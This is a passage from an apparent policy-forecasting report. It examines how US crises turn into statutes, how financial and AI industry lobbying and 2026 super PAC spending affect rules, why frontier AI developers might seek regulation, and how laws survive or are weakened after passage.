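| Second 737 MAX crash, March 10, 2019 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 27, 2020 | 22 |
| Lehman Brothers' failure, September 15, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 21, 2010 | 22 |
| Adulterated ginger extract, 1930 | None | – |
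| Deepwater Horizon, April 20, 2010 | None on drilling safety | – |
| West, Texas, April 17, 2013 | None | – |
| East Palestine, February 3, 2023 | None by November 2026 | – |

For the six crises that led to a statute, the median time from crisis to law is about 12 and a half months, with a range of 1.5 to 22 months. Adding just two shootings, Virginia Tech at about nine months and Uvalde at one month, would lower the median to under nine months. The times also depend on the starting date. Sarbanes-Oxley took 35 days if measured from WorldCom's announcement instead of Enron's bankruptcy, and the aircraft law took 26 months if measured from the first 737 MAX crash.

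Counting only the successes makes reform seem certain and fairly quick. Including the four failures, six of the ten crises led to a statute, and the median time to a statute rises to 22 months, because half of the ten had produced no statute before then. The usual wait of about a year applies only to crises that lead to a law, so a forecaster can't use it alone to predict a law within a year of a new crisis. Even six in ten is surely too high for crises in general, because all ten cases are well known and crises that changed nothing are easily forgotten.

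Three of the ten crises produced a law within a year, and three of the other seven did in the second year. The remaining four have not produced one since. These cases suggest that one year without a law is too soon to give up on reform, but that the chance is much smaller after two.

Part of the reason is probably that each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by the end of it expire. Five of the six statutes in the table became law in the same Congress as the crisis, the aircraft law one week before that Congress ended. A crisis in the spring after an election leaves Congress well over a year to act, while one in the autumn of an election year leaves it a few weeks.

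### What lengthens or closes a window

In *Political Bubbles*, one of three books reviewed in The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?*, the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal argue that the American response to a financial crisis is typically weak and delayed until power changes hands. The crash of October 1929 fits this pattern well. The main banking and securities laws began to pass only in 1933, after Republicans had lost both the White House and Congress. Banks had also kept failing since the crash, which gave voters new reasons to care. An election can therefore revive a chance for reform that seemed to have passed years before. Dodd-Frank was an exception to the usual delay because Lehman failed just seven weeks before the 2008 election, which gave Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in Congress.

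A new majority is often not enough to pass reform, because it usually takes 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. McCarty and his co-authors therefore look at the sixtieth senator, counting from the side that wants the reform. For Dodd-Frank that was Scott Brown, a Republican, so the bill could go no further than he would accept. After a crisis, that senator's opinion may be a better guide to the law than public opinion.

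A bill with little chance on its own has a better one if supporters can attach it to a law that Congress has to renew by a fixed date. Ohio's rail safety bill expired in January 2025, but a new version emerged in May 2026 when President Trump endorsed it while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. A House committee then voted 54 to 11 to add it to a large transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The existing transport law was due to expire on September 30.

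That deadline turned out to be flexible. In June, the senators in charge blamed delays on the number of committees sharing the bill (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). In July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of those committees, was leaning against adding rail safety to any temporary extension (Ogozalek and Marquette, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*, 2026). Congress then extended the existing policy in a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2, according to *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup* (Jeans-Gail, 2026).

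The November election will replace many members of the House transport committee. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) wants the new members to drop the transport bill, while the Democrat likely to lead the committee wants to start from it. The rail measure, which an election revived, still isn't law more than three years after the public lost interest in the derailment, and the November election may delay it again.

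A competing crisis is the most obvious threat to a reform, since officials have limited time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists outside shocks and competing demands among the reasons that issues never reach the agenda. The 737 MAX law is a partial counterexample. The pandemic took up much of Congress's time in 2020, but the law passed as part of the year-end package that included pandemic relief. A competing crisis can crowd out a bill and then lead to a larger one that includes it, provided the smaller bill is finished and has few opponents.

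A second incident restarts the period in which reform is possible, as WorldCom and the second 737 MAX crash did. Both cases fit the finding that repeated events create chances for reform more reliably than single events do.

An official inquiry can delay action, because it gives legislators a respectable reason to wait for the report, but it can also renew attention to an old disaster. The commission on the September 2001 attacks published its report in July 2004. Congress passed a law reorganizing the intelligence agencies that December, 39 months after the attacks but less than five months after the report. The inquiry into the East Palestine derailment has had less effect so far. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published its findings in 2024, and they shaped the rail bill. The train had passed three detectors that showed a wheel bearing getting hotter,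 but the railroad's policy did not require the crew to stop until it was too late, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require such detectors, as the board recommended, but it has not had the votes to pass.

### Why ready-made bills tend to win

If attention fades in weeks, nobody has time to write a complicated law from scratch. Also, the sponsors of a bill that has been around for years already know who objects to it and what concessions would win them over.

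Congress had argued over oil spill bills for fourteen years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. A main obstacle was that shipping and oil companies wanted a single federal limit on liability to pre-empt stricter state laws, and some coastal senators refused. After the spill, both chambers passed bills before the end of 1989, but they took until the next summer to reconcile them. The final law, the Oil Pollution Act, left the states free to be stricter. The spill therefore broke the deadlock in those senators' favour, on terms that the earlier bills had already set.

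The first draft also shapes the negotiation. Barney Frank, who steered Dodd-Frank through the House, accepted the framework of the Obama administration's bill and adjusted the details. The consumer protection bureau, one of its main parts, came from a proposal that the law professor Elizabeth Warren had published in 2007, a year before Lehman failed. By contrast, an amendment to limit the size of the largest banks lost in the Senate by nearly two to one. One of its sponsors, Ted Kaufman, was trying to change a bill that others had written, and he did not sit on the Banking Committee. His aide Jeff Connaughton later complained that senators outside the committee knew less about the bill than the lobbyists did. Kaufman might have lost anyway, since many of his colleagues disagreed with him.

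A weakness of this argument is that members introduce thousands of bills in every Congress, so almost any law that passes will have an earlier version, and so will many bills that fail. A finished proposal seems nearly necessary for a fast reform but, as the rail bill shows, it is not enough.

### What is known about preparing for a window

*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 essay by gabsherm, applies this reasoning to AI. Gabsherm hypothesizes that people worried about AI risks could influence policy more after an AI crisis if they prepared earlier. The essay is the first in a series meant to test this hypothesis, so it presents an argument but no results yet.

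The essay claims that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine almost all the content of crisis legislation, and gives three examples. After September 11, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, a law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the hack became public. The essay also traces the 2008 bank rescue to a three-page Treasury proposal written months earlier.

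The last example needs correcting. Treasury staff wrote a rescue plan in April 2008, but it was a longer memo. The three-page draft bill dates from that September, and the House voted down a much longer version before Congress passed the rescue. Preparing early gave the Treasury a starting point, but Congress still changed a good deal.

A larger problem, which the essay partly acknowledges, is that the prepared people in all three examples were inside government. The series is supposed to explain how outside advocates could get the same influence, but according to the essay, very little work exists on this question, even in other fields. Its suggestions are sensible guesses, such as building relationships with congressional staff over years and keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. It also cites similar advice from Chatham House, a British think tank. The essay doesn't compare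 its three examples with equally well-prepared proposals that failed, so we can't tell how much preparation raises the chance of success.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frontier developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect the response to them. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in advance for how they would respond to given scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because a filed plan would limit their freedom later.

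Mengesha also notes that AI accidents, unlike most nuclear incidents and disease outbreaks, don't fall into clear categories. This makes it harder to draft a law in advance too. The people who drafted the oil spill bills knew that the next disaster would be a spill. Someone drafting an AI bill today has to choose between a narrow text that may not fit the accident and a broad one that gives opponents more to object to.

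## What does lobbying change, and when?

Companies lobby in every phase of the regulatory cycle, but they seem to get the most for their money when few others are paying attention. In American finance, lobbying was associated with looser rules before the 2008 crisis and with delays and exemptions after the Dodd-Frank Act passed. While Congress was writing the Act, however, the largest banks lost some of the fights they cared about most.

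### In the boom: keeping rules away

Between 2002 and 2006, two of the largest American mortgage lenders spent heavily on political donations and lobbying: Ameriquest spent $20.5 million and Countrywide $8.7 million. Both companies fought state laws against predatory lending, meaning loans on terms that exploit the borrower. *Making Friends* (Finance & Development, 2011), by International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan and Prachi Mishra, examines whether such spending worked. It classifies 51 federal bills from 2000 to 2006 by whether they tightened or loosened financial regulation. The tightening bills were about a third as likely to become law as the loosening ones.

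That gap alone doesn't show that lobbying mattered, since the party in power favoured deregulation anyway. The votes of individual legislators are better evidence. Legislators were more likely to vote for deregulation the more the affected firms spent on lobbying. They also tended to vote that way if a lobbyist working on the bill had once worked for them, and in those cases extra spending made little difference. *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (Igan and Mishra 2014), the later version of the study, linked both spending and connections to legislators switching their position towards deregulation, which a fixed ideology can't explain.

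The most detailed study, *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011), looks at the lenders themselves. It matches federal lobbying reports to mortgage records for almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2007, and uses the reports to identify which lenders had lobbied on mortgage lending and securities rules.

The average mortgage was 1.97 times the borrower's yearly income. For lenders that lobbied on these rules, the ratio was about 0.15 higher, after allowing for local conditions and the lender's size and type of business. For a borrower earning $60,000, that means a loan of about $127,000 instead of $118,000. When a lender's lobbying spending rose by one standard deviation, the share of its loans that it sold to investors rose by 11 percent, and its lending grew 3 percentage points faster. In areas where the lobbying lenders had expanded fastest, more borrowers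 were behind on their payments in 2008.

Igan and colleagues found that lenders that lobbied on unrelated matters, such as money laundering, made less risky mortgages. This makes it less likely that lenders that lobby are simply more willing to take risks. They also found that when a state passed a law against predatory lending, lenders that lobbied more cut their loan-to-income ratios more than others did, which suggests that the absence of such a law had allowed them to take more risk.

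Igan and colleagues don't claim that lobbying caused the risky lending, since lenders that already made risky loans had more reason to lobby. This distinction matters less to a forecaster, because in either case the companies that a rule would constrain most spend the most to stop it. Between 1999 and 2006 they usually succeeded, and 93 percent of the bills to tighten the rules never became law.

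### In the crisis: shaping the bill

Woolley and Ziegler (2011), in *The Two‐Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States*, describe how the White House and Congress tried in 2009 and 2010 to satisfy both the largest financial firms, whose cooperation they needed to manage the crisis, and grass-roots groups that wanted stricter rules. The firms blocked many of the measures they disliked most. But they couldn't stop the proposals of two well-known outsiders with White House backing, Elizabeth Warren's consumer bureau and the limits on banks' trading proposed by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

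The consumer bureau at first seemed unlikely to be created. Kus (2016) reports in *Dodd-Frank* that when Senator Christopher Dodd proposed building the bill around consumer protection, other legislators looked at him as if he were crazy. At hearings in July 2009, the bankers' associations all opposed a new agency.

But they didn't agree on who had caused the crisis. The association of small community banks blamed a few giant firms, and Representative Barney Frank publicly warned small banks not to let their "big, big brothers" use them as shelter. The small banks dropped their opposition once the bill limited the bureau's direct supervision to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Kus thinks this split was critical. By then, small banks had more political influence than large ones, partly because the large ones had lost much of theirs in the crash.

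Something similar happened in 1933, when small rural banks campaigned for federal deposit insurance. The large banks objected that they would end up subsidizing the small ones, and President Roosevelt threatened a veto, but the small banks won. Two cases can't prove a rule, and in 2010 the Democrats also had large majorities. The small banks came round that year only after getting a partial exemption. A divided industry may make a law both easier to pass and narrower.

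The large banks did better on the pre-emption clause, which few voters would have noticed. They complained that the bill would expose them to the consumer laws of 50 states. Melissa Bean, who led a group of 68 moderate Democrats in the House, held up the bill until its sponsors compromised on how far states could go beyond federal law.

### In rule-writing: delay and exemptions

Dodd-Frank left hundreds of decisions to agencies, and the financial industry lobbied them far more than anyone else did. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the agencies' records of the meetings they held about the Volcker rule before publishing a draft in October 2011. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93 percent of those meetings. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, counted about 1,300 meetings between three federal agencies and the twenty most active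 banks and banking associations in the two years after the Act, compared with about 240 for groups that wanted stricter rules.

These figures measure access, which isn't the same as influence. An agency writing a derivatives rule needs facts that only the banks have, and it may hear the same objection forty times without changing its mind. But lawyers do much of the lobbying without registering as lobbyists, so the official totals understate spending on it. Wilmarth puts the financial industry's spending on lobbying and campaigns at more than $8.6 billion between 1998 and 2012.

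Besides lobbying the agencies, the industry sued them, often arguing that they had not properly weighed a rule's costs against its benefits. It also helped elect a Republican majority in the House, whose leaders introduced bills to repeal parts of the Act or restrict the agencies' budgets. These efforts probably explain much of the delay, though agencies with hundreds of rules to write would have missed some deadlines anyway.

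The banks managed this while the public still disliked them. In June 2012 only 21 percent of Americans told Gallup that they had much confidence in banks, down from 41 percent in 2007. In March 2013 the Senate voted 99 to 0 for a nonbinding resolution against government subsidies for the largest banks. A bill a month later would have made those banks hold much more capital, but the Obama administration didn't support it and it never passed. Public hostility to an industry doesn't protect a rule if few people follow what happens to it.

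*After Dodd-Frank* gives the main evidence on the other side. It finds that when agencies wrote the rules on derivatives trading and the stability of the financial system, small advocacy groups did much better against the industry than most theories predict. These groups kept the goals of the reform in public view and brought their own experts and analysis to debates that banks usually have to themselves. Their alliance with other groups also kept the industry from dominating as it had in earlier reforms.

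This is compatible with the meeting counts, because a few well-informed opponents can end the industry's monopoly on expertise. It also gives those who want stricter rules a cheaper option than matching the banks' budgets. But two areas are a small sample of the 390 rules the Act required. Such an alliance also needs people and money for years after the crisis, when donors lose interest.

### Afterwards: repeal

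Votes to weaken Dodd-Frank are an unusually good test of what lobbying changes, because many of the legislators had voted to pass the Act. *Incentives Matter (Congress and Wall Street edition)* (2017) describes a study of five such votes in the House between 2013 and 2015, which concentrates on representatives who had supported the Act and later voted to dismantle key parts of it. They changed sides while staying in the same party and much the same district, which rules out many of the usual explanations.

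For every $100,000 that a Democrat received from the financial sector, the odds of breaking with the party's majority rose by 13.9 percent. Democrats who sided with the banks had often received $200,000 to $300,000, which raised the odds by 25 to 40 percent. A 40 percent increase in the odds would raise a member's chance of switching from one in five to about one in four. That is a modest effect on one member, but it can decide a close vote. The donations may have gone to members who were already wavering, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

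The industry's clearest success of this kind came in December 2014, when Congress repealed most of the requirement to move risky derivatives out of insured banks. The repeal was part of a huge spending bill, so members who disliked it had to accept it or vote against funding the government. Wilson and Rebala (2014), in *Wall Street Money Can Predict How Democrats Vote. Here's How*, found that money from the financial sector helped predict which Democrats voted for the bill.

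The evidence that lobbying has an effect is strongest for the boom, where researchers can examine both legislators' votes and lenders' behaviour, and tests rule out some other explanations. The evidence is second strongest for repeal. Rule-writing may well matter more to companies than either, but legislators don't vote on each draft, so researchers rely on meeting logs and case studies. The evidence of industry power is weakest for the crisis itself.

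### The AI industry's money

There is no exact total for federal lobbying on AI. Companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each issue. Igan and colleagues divided each firm's spending evenly among its issues, so a firm that spent $300 on three issues was counted as spending $100 on each. That works for a large sample but could be badly wrong for Meta, which spent more than $24 million in 2024 on issues ranging from AI to children's safety.

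Lobbying totals are more informative for companies whose only business is AI. OpenAI increased its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic, another frontier developer, increased its spending from $280,000 to $720,000. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before.

The industry has spent far more on elections. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates or coordinate with them. The center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, argues that the AI donors copied the crypto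 industry.

The crypto model is Fairshake, a super PAC network. In 2024 it spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and took credit when he lost. It also gives smaller sums to many candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that this rewards friends of the industry and produces an impressive win rate, which makes other legislators wary of crossing the industry. In 2025 Congress passed the stablecoin law the industry wanted. Nobody can say how much fear of Fairshake contributed, but the AI industry had reason to think the model worked.

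Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would pre-empt state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has also been one of Fairshake's main funders. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

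Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them. So the campaign against Bores kept one sponsor of AI rules out of Congress but probably didn't reduce the number of votes for such rules.

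The networks were much more cautious in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future made the largest such bet, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

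| Network | What it wants | Spending in the 2026 elections | How its candidates fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Crypto rules that suit the industry | $154.5 million, about half of it for candidates who lost | Won 74 of 74 races where they were favourites, 10 of 18 competitive ones |
| Leading the Future | Light AI rules, one national standard | More than $8.1 million against Bores; about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats | Bores lost; Graham lost in South Carolina; a House Republican lost in Montana; a House Democrat won in Florida |
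| Public First | Stronger AI safeguards | About $15 million for Bores; smaller sums in other races | Bores lost; a House Republican lost in Florida; a Senate Republican won in Nebraska |

AI super PACs from both camps spent $79 million across 68 seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Fairshake suffered the most expensive defeat when Brown won his return to the Senate despite the $64 million the crypto industry spent to stop him. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

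Part of the explanation is that Democrats did well and much of the money in close races had gone to Republicans. But the result also fits the record in finance, where money had the least effect when the public was paying attention. Opponents can even use a donation from an unpopular industry against the candidate who received it. The industry could still have considerable influence in the next Congress, because many of the candidates it backed in safe seats will be there. Finance money also seems to have mattered mostly in votes on technical provisions, years after the elections that had made the subject prominent.

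### Why would a frontier developer ask for regulation?

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal policy that would shield AI companies from state laws. Companies in other industries have also asked for rules. The bankers who opposed the consumer bureau in 2009 wanted Congress to regulate their non-bank rivals, which they said had made 94 percent of high-cost mortgages.

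A company may lobby for federal regulation to pre-empt state laws. If it operates in every state, it may prefer one federal law to many state laws, even if the federal law is somewhat strict, and it will certainly prefer a light one. It may also want to burden rivals. If complying with a testing rule costs any developer $5 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue but half for a start-up with $10 million. The company's leaders may also sincerely think that the technology is dangerous and that competition prevents any one developer from being careful alone.

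These motives often lead to the same public statement, so a forecaster has to look at the details of what a company supports.

| Motive | What the company would favour | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | A federal law that overrides state laws and adds little | Support for a strict state law, or for a federal law that lets states go further |
| Burdening rivals | Costly duties on every developer, or duties it already meets | Support for exempting smaller companies, or for duties that cost it more than its rivals |
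| Sincere concern | Duties that would slow or constrain the company itself | Private lobbying to soften the same duties during rule-writing |

Leading the Future's position is the easiest to interpret. It wants a national standard, which could be strict, but it also wants light regulation, so avoiding state rules is probably a large part of the appeal. Anthropic's support for Public First is harder to interpret. Backing stronger safeguards is consistent with sincere concern, but a developer that already tests its models carefully would also pay less to comply with a testing law than a rival that doesn't. Separating these motives would require seeing whether Anthropic still supported a rule that cost it more than it cost its competitors.

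Even good data may not show why companies lobby. With records on thousands of lenders, Igan and colleagues could not firmly establish whether banks lobbied to share what they knew about the market or to win special treatment. Motives may be even harder to identify in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each may have several motives at once. For example, a company that cares about safety can also sincerely object to following fifty different state laws.

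The motive still matters for a forecast because it affects what the company does after the law passes. A developer that mainly wanted to pre-empt state laws has little reason to defend the federal rules once those laws are gone, and may join the effort to weaken them. One that gains an advantage over its rivals will probably defend the rules while the advantage lasts, as audit firms have defended the attestation requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley. A sincerely worried developer might defend them even against its own interests, but whether it would do so is hardest to predict in a boom, when rivals are growing fast and the harm it fears has not happened.

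## Which rules last, and which are weakened?

Congress rarely repeals a major law, and the risk of repeal drops sharply once the law is about ten years old. More often, a law remains law while delays, exemptions and small budgets remove part of its effect. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both whether a new rule will still exist and how much it will still require.

### How long laws and programmes survive

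The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked the federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, summarized their results on a Niskanen Center podcast in 2021. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending, which implies that between a third and two-fifths of programmes would do so in their first decade. The chance of ending outright was about 1 percent a year over the same period, and about 15 percent of programmes were gone within 20 years.

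These figures are hazard rates, the chance that something happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who compiled a dataset of major repeals since 1877, found that the hazard of repeal rises for about ten years after a law is signed and then falls. Patashnik attributes this to the time a law needs to build a group of supporters.

However, the average yearly chance of a rule ending would fall with age even if no individual rule became safer, because the fragile ones tend to end first. Suppose half of all rules are fragile, with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1 percent chance. The average is 5.5 percent in the first year. Ten years later, most of the fragile rules have ended, and the average for the survivors is about 3.5 percent. So an old rule is fairly likely to last whether or not individual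 rules become safer with age, but a fragile new rule may not become safe just by lasting a while.

Close state referendums offer a cleaner test of whether passing a policy has lasting effects. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of an economics paper, describes more than 800 state policies since 1900 whose referendums were decided by 2.5 percentage points or less. Policies that barely passed were about as popular as those that barely failed, so later differences between them are mostly due to the vote's outcome. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that failed.

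The paper found no sign that policies won more support over time, which counts against Patashnik's explanation. Its own explanation is that people stop thinking about the issue, so nobody tries to reverse the result. Coffee instead expects fading attention to let industry weaken the rules. Both can be right, because the paper records whether some version of a policy is in force, not how strict it is. The audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley would count as surviving, although it never took effect for the smallest companies. The paper also found hints that policies with more room for negotiation, such as taxes, persist less.

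### Features that help a rule survive

A rule's most reliable protection is probably an organized group that gains from it. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that retired people would mobilize to protect Medicare, the health insurance programme he signed in 1965, and it has been a great political success since. Patashnik lists thinly spread benefits combined with large losses for a few as a warning sign. Most safety rules fit this pattern. He gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, because on complex subjects the public has not yet seen what the law does.

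Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* compares six federal reforms that aimed to benefit the general public. Congress deregulated air fares in 1978 and later closed the agency that had controlled them, while airlines rebuilt their networks around open competition. These changes made the old regulation very hard to restore. In 1996 Congress passed a law to phase out crop subsidies, but the farm lobby and the committees that served it stayed in place, and large payments resumed within a few years. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) concludes from the book that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made. Because the six cases were hand-picked, they can suggest why reforms last or fail but not how often they succeed.

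Two more recent laws show that having beneficiaries does not always protect a law. After the 2024 election, Ragusa judged in *Undoing Past Policies* that President Biden's laws subsidizing computer chips and clean energy both had a good chance of surviving, because companies and Republican districts stood to lose billions. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy credits prematurely. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, but it ended or shortened many of the clean energy credits. Both laws had organized defenders, but the Republican majority saw clean energy as a Democratic cause.

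A rule is also safer once companies have spent money to comply with it. Power companies fought a 2012 federal limit on mercury from coal plants, then spent about $18 billion to meet it. When the Trump administration reconsidered the rule in 2018, their trade groups asked it to leave the limit alone, and the limit stayed. But Maltzman and Shipan, political scientists who study how laws change, point out that companies hold back spending on compliance if they expect a law to change. A rule that looks temporary therefore gains fewer defenders and is less likely to last.

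A rule also needs an agency with staff and money. On the same podcast as Patashnik, Stuart Kasdin reported that entitlements, whose funding continues without a yearly vote, tend to survive better than other programmes. Fees can have a similar effect, as they have for the audit board. Regulators' traditional independence from the president now protects them less. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president may remove a commissioner of an independent agency, according to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court rules 6-3 for presidential removal of independent agency commissioner* (2026). Even a regulator with secure funding can now change direction soon after an election.

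Clear statutory text forces opponents to go through Congress to weaken a rule. Dodd-Frank put its $50 billion line for strict bank supervision in the statute, and raising the line took eight years and a new law. The Volcker rule, by contrast, depends on what counts as trading for a bank's own profit, which agencies mostly define. The original rule presumed that any position held for less than 60 days was such a trade, and Coffee reports that regulators proposed dropping that presumption in 2018. Vague text also gives courts more room to change what a law does. But a precise number goes out of date, which gives opponents a fair reason to reopen the law.

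Rules are also more likely to last if people feel the benefits early. Patashnik thinks the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, struggled at first partly because its costs were visible at once and some of its main benefits came three or four years later. Scheffler (2024) examines parts of that law that Congress or the courts removed, some before they took effect. He attributes their removal partly to a trade-off between passing a law and making it hard to undo. For example, delaying a provision can win the last few votes but give opponents years to organize before anyone benefits.

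The evidence on whether broad initial support makes laws last is mixed. Ragusa and Birkhead found that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party, even if the total vote is the same. But Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Congress also amended laws sooner if they were passed under divided government, when no single party controls the presidency and both chambers.

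The two findings concern different outcomes. Maltzman and Shipan count amendments, including those that strengthen a law. A compromise between rivals often leaves gaps that someone later wants to fill. A party-line law may be more coherent, but it gives the other party a reason to attack all of it. Broad support thus seems to protect a law from repeal better than from revision, though not always. In 1988 Congress added insurance against catastrophic illness to Medicare with large majorities from both parties. It repealed most of the law the next year, after retired people objected to paying for it.

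### How rules weaken without a repeal

Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced over 60 years into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass. Sponsors of a new law can add provisions until they have enough votes, but sponsors of a repeal can offer only a return to the previous policy, and the law's beneficiaries and the party that passed it resist. Opponents therefore look for easier routes, and the earliest is to prevent a rule from being made.

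Agencies missed many of Dodd-Frank's deadlines and never finalized some of its rules, such as the limits on bankers' bonuses. A 2011 draft of those limits would have let each large bank's board decide which employees below the top executives could cause the bank a serious loss, and boards have a strong incentive to name few. Coffee describes how even that draft failed, as did a stricter one in 2016.

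Rules that do take effect can weaken in many other ways.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Postponement | Congress twice delayed a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it |
| Exemption | In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule |
| Court ruling | In 2012 the Supreme Court made the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid optional for states, and ten still had not joined in early 2024 |
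| Lost budget | Congress gave the tax agency about $80 billion in 2022, much of it for enforcement, and had taken back more than $20 billion by spring 2024 |
| Lax enforcement | The SEC turned to cases involving small investors and sued few public companies in the first years of the Trump administration |
| Fast-track cancellation | In May 2025 Congress cancelled a limit on bank overdraft fees five months before it was due to start |
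| Expiry | The federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023 |
| Repeal | Congress set a national speed limit during the oil crisis of the 1970s and repealed it in 1995 |

Congress overturned the overdraft limit under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority in both chambers if the president signs. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. *Beyond Republicans and the Disapproval of Regulations* (2023) argues that the common view of the act, as a way for Republicans to cancel the last rules of a departing Democratic president, is an incomplete account of how legislators use it. An agency that adopts a rule in a president's last months takes a risk of cancellation that it would have avoided by finishing a year earlier.

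Few people notice a missed deadline or a shortage of inspectors, but a repeal needs a public vote, and the attempt alone can revive a law's supporters. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three great repeal drives in domestic policy since 1900: against Prohibition, part of a 1947 labour law and the Affordable Care Act. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded.

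### Should crisis laws expire?

The Yale law professor Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that laws passed in a financial crisis are usually bad and too hard to undo. Legislators rush to adopt ready-made proposals, often written for some other problem, before anyone knows what caused the crisis. Leaving the details to agencies also lets legislators blame the agencies if the law fails. The checks and balances of American government then make the mistakes hard to correct. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes the result as a one-way ratchet.

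Her remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. She would combine it with a formal review, held once people understood the crisis better and were no longer angry. She would also let agencies grant waivers and use small experiments to find out what works.

Coffee replies that Congress would usually pass nothing if it waited for calm, since he thinks the public can beat organized interests only in a crisis. He objects to sunset clauses for the same reason. They would give the industry a second chance to defeat a rule after its opponents had stopped paying attention.

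Both scholars agree that crises produce financial laws. Romano (2024) supports this with a runs test, which checks whether events cluster in time more than expected by chance. Crisis-driven statutes cluster strongly, while other important financial statutes do not. This is limited evidence, since laws classed as crisis-driven are bound to cluster around crises. In her second, more useful test, Congress was significantly more likely to pass a major financial statute in a crisis year than in other years.

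Romano and Coffee disagree about whether the laws then last, largely because they count different things. Romano counts acts of Congress. By her count, it took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement, eleven to make small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and decades to repeal Glass-Steagall's separation of banking businesses. But the SEC had never applied the audit requirement to those small companies, and the Federal Reserve had been loosening Glass-Steagall since 1987. Coffee counts what agencies do, and by that measure the laws are weakened quite often.

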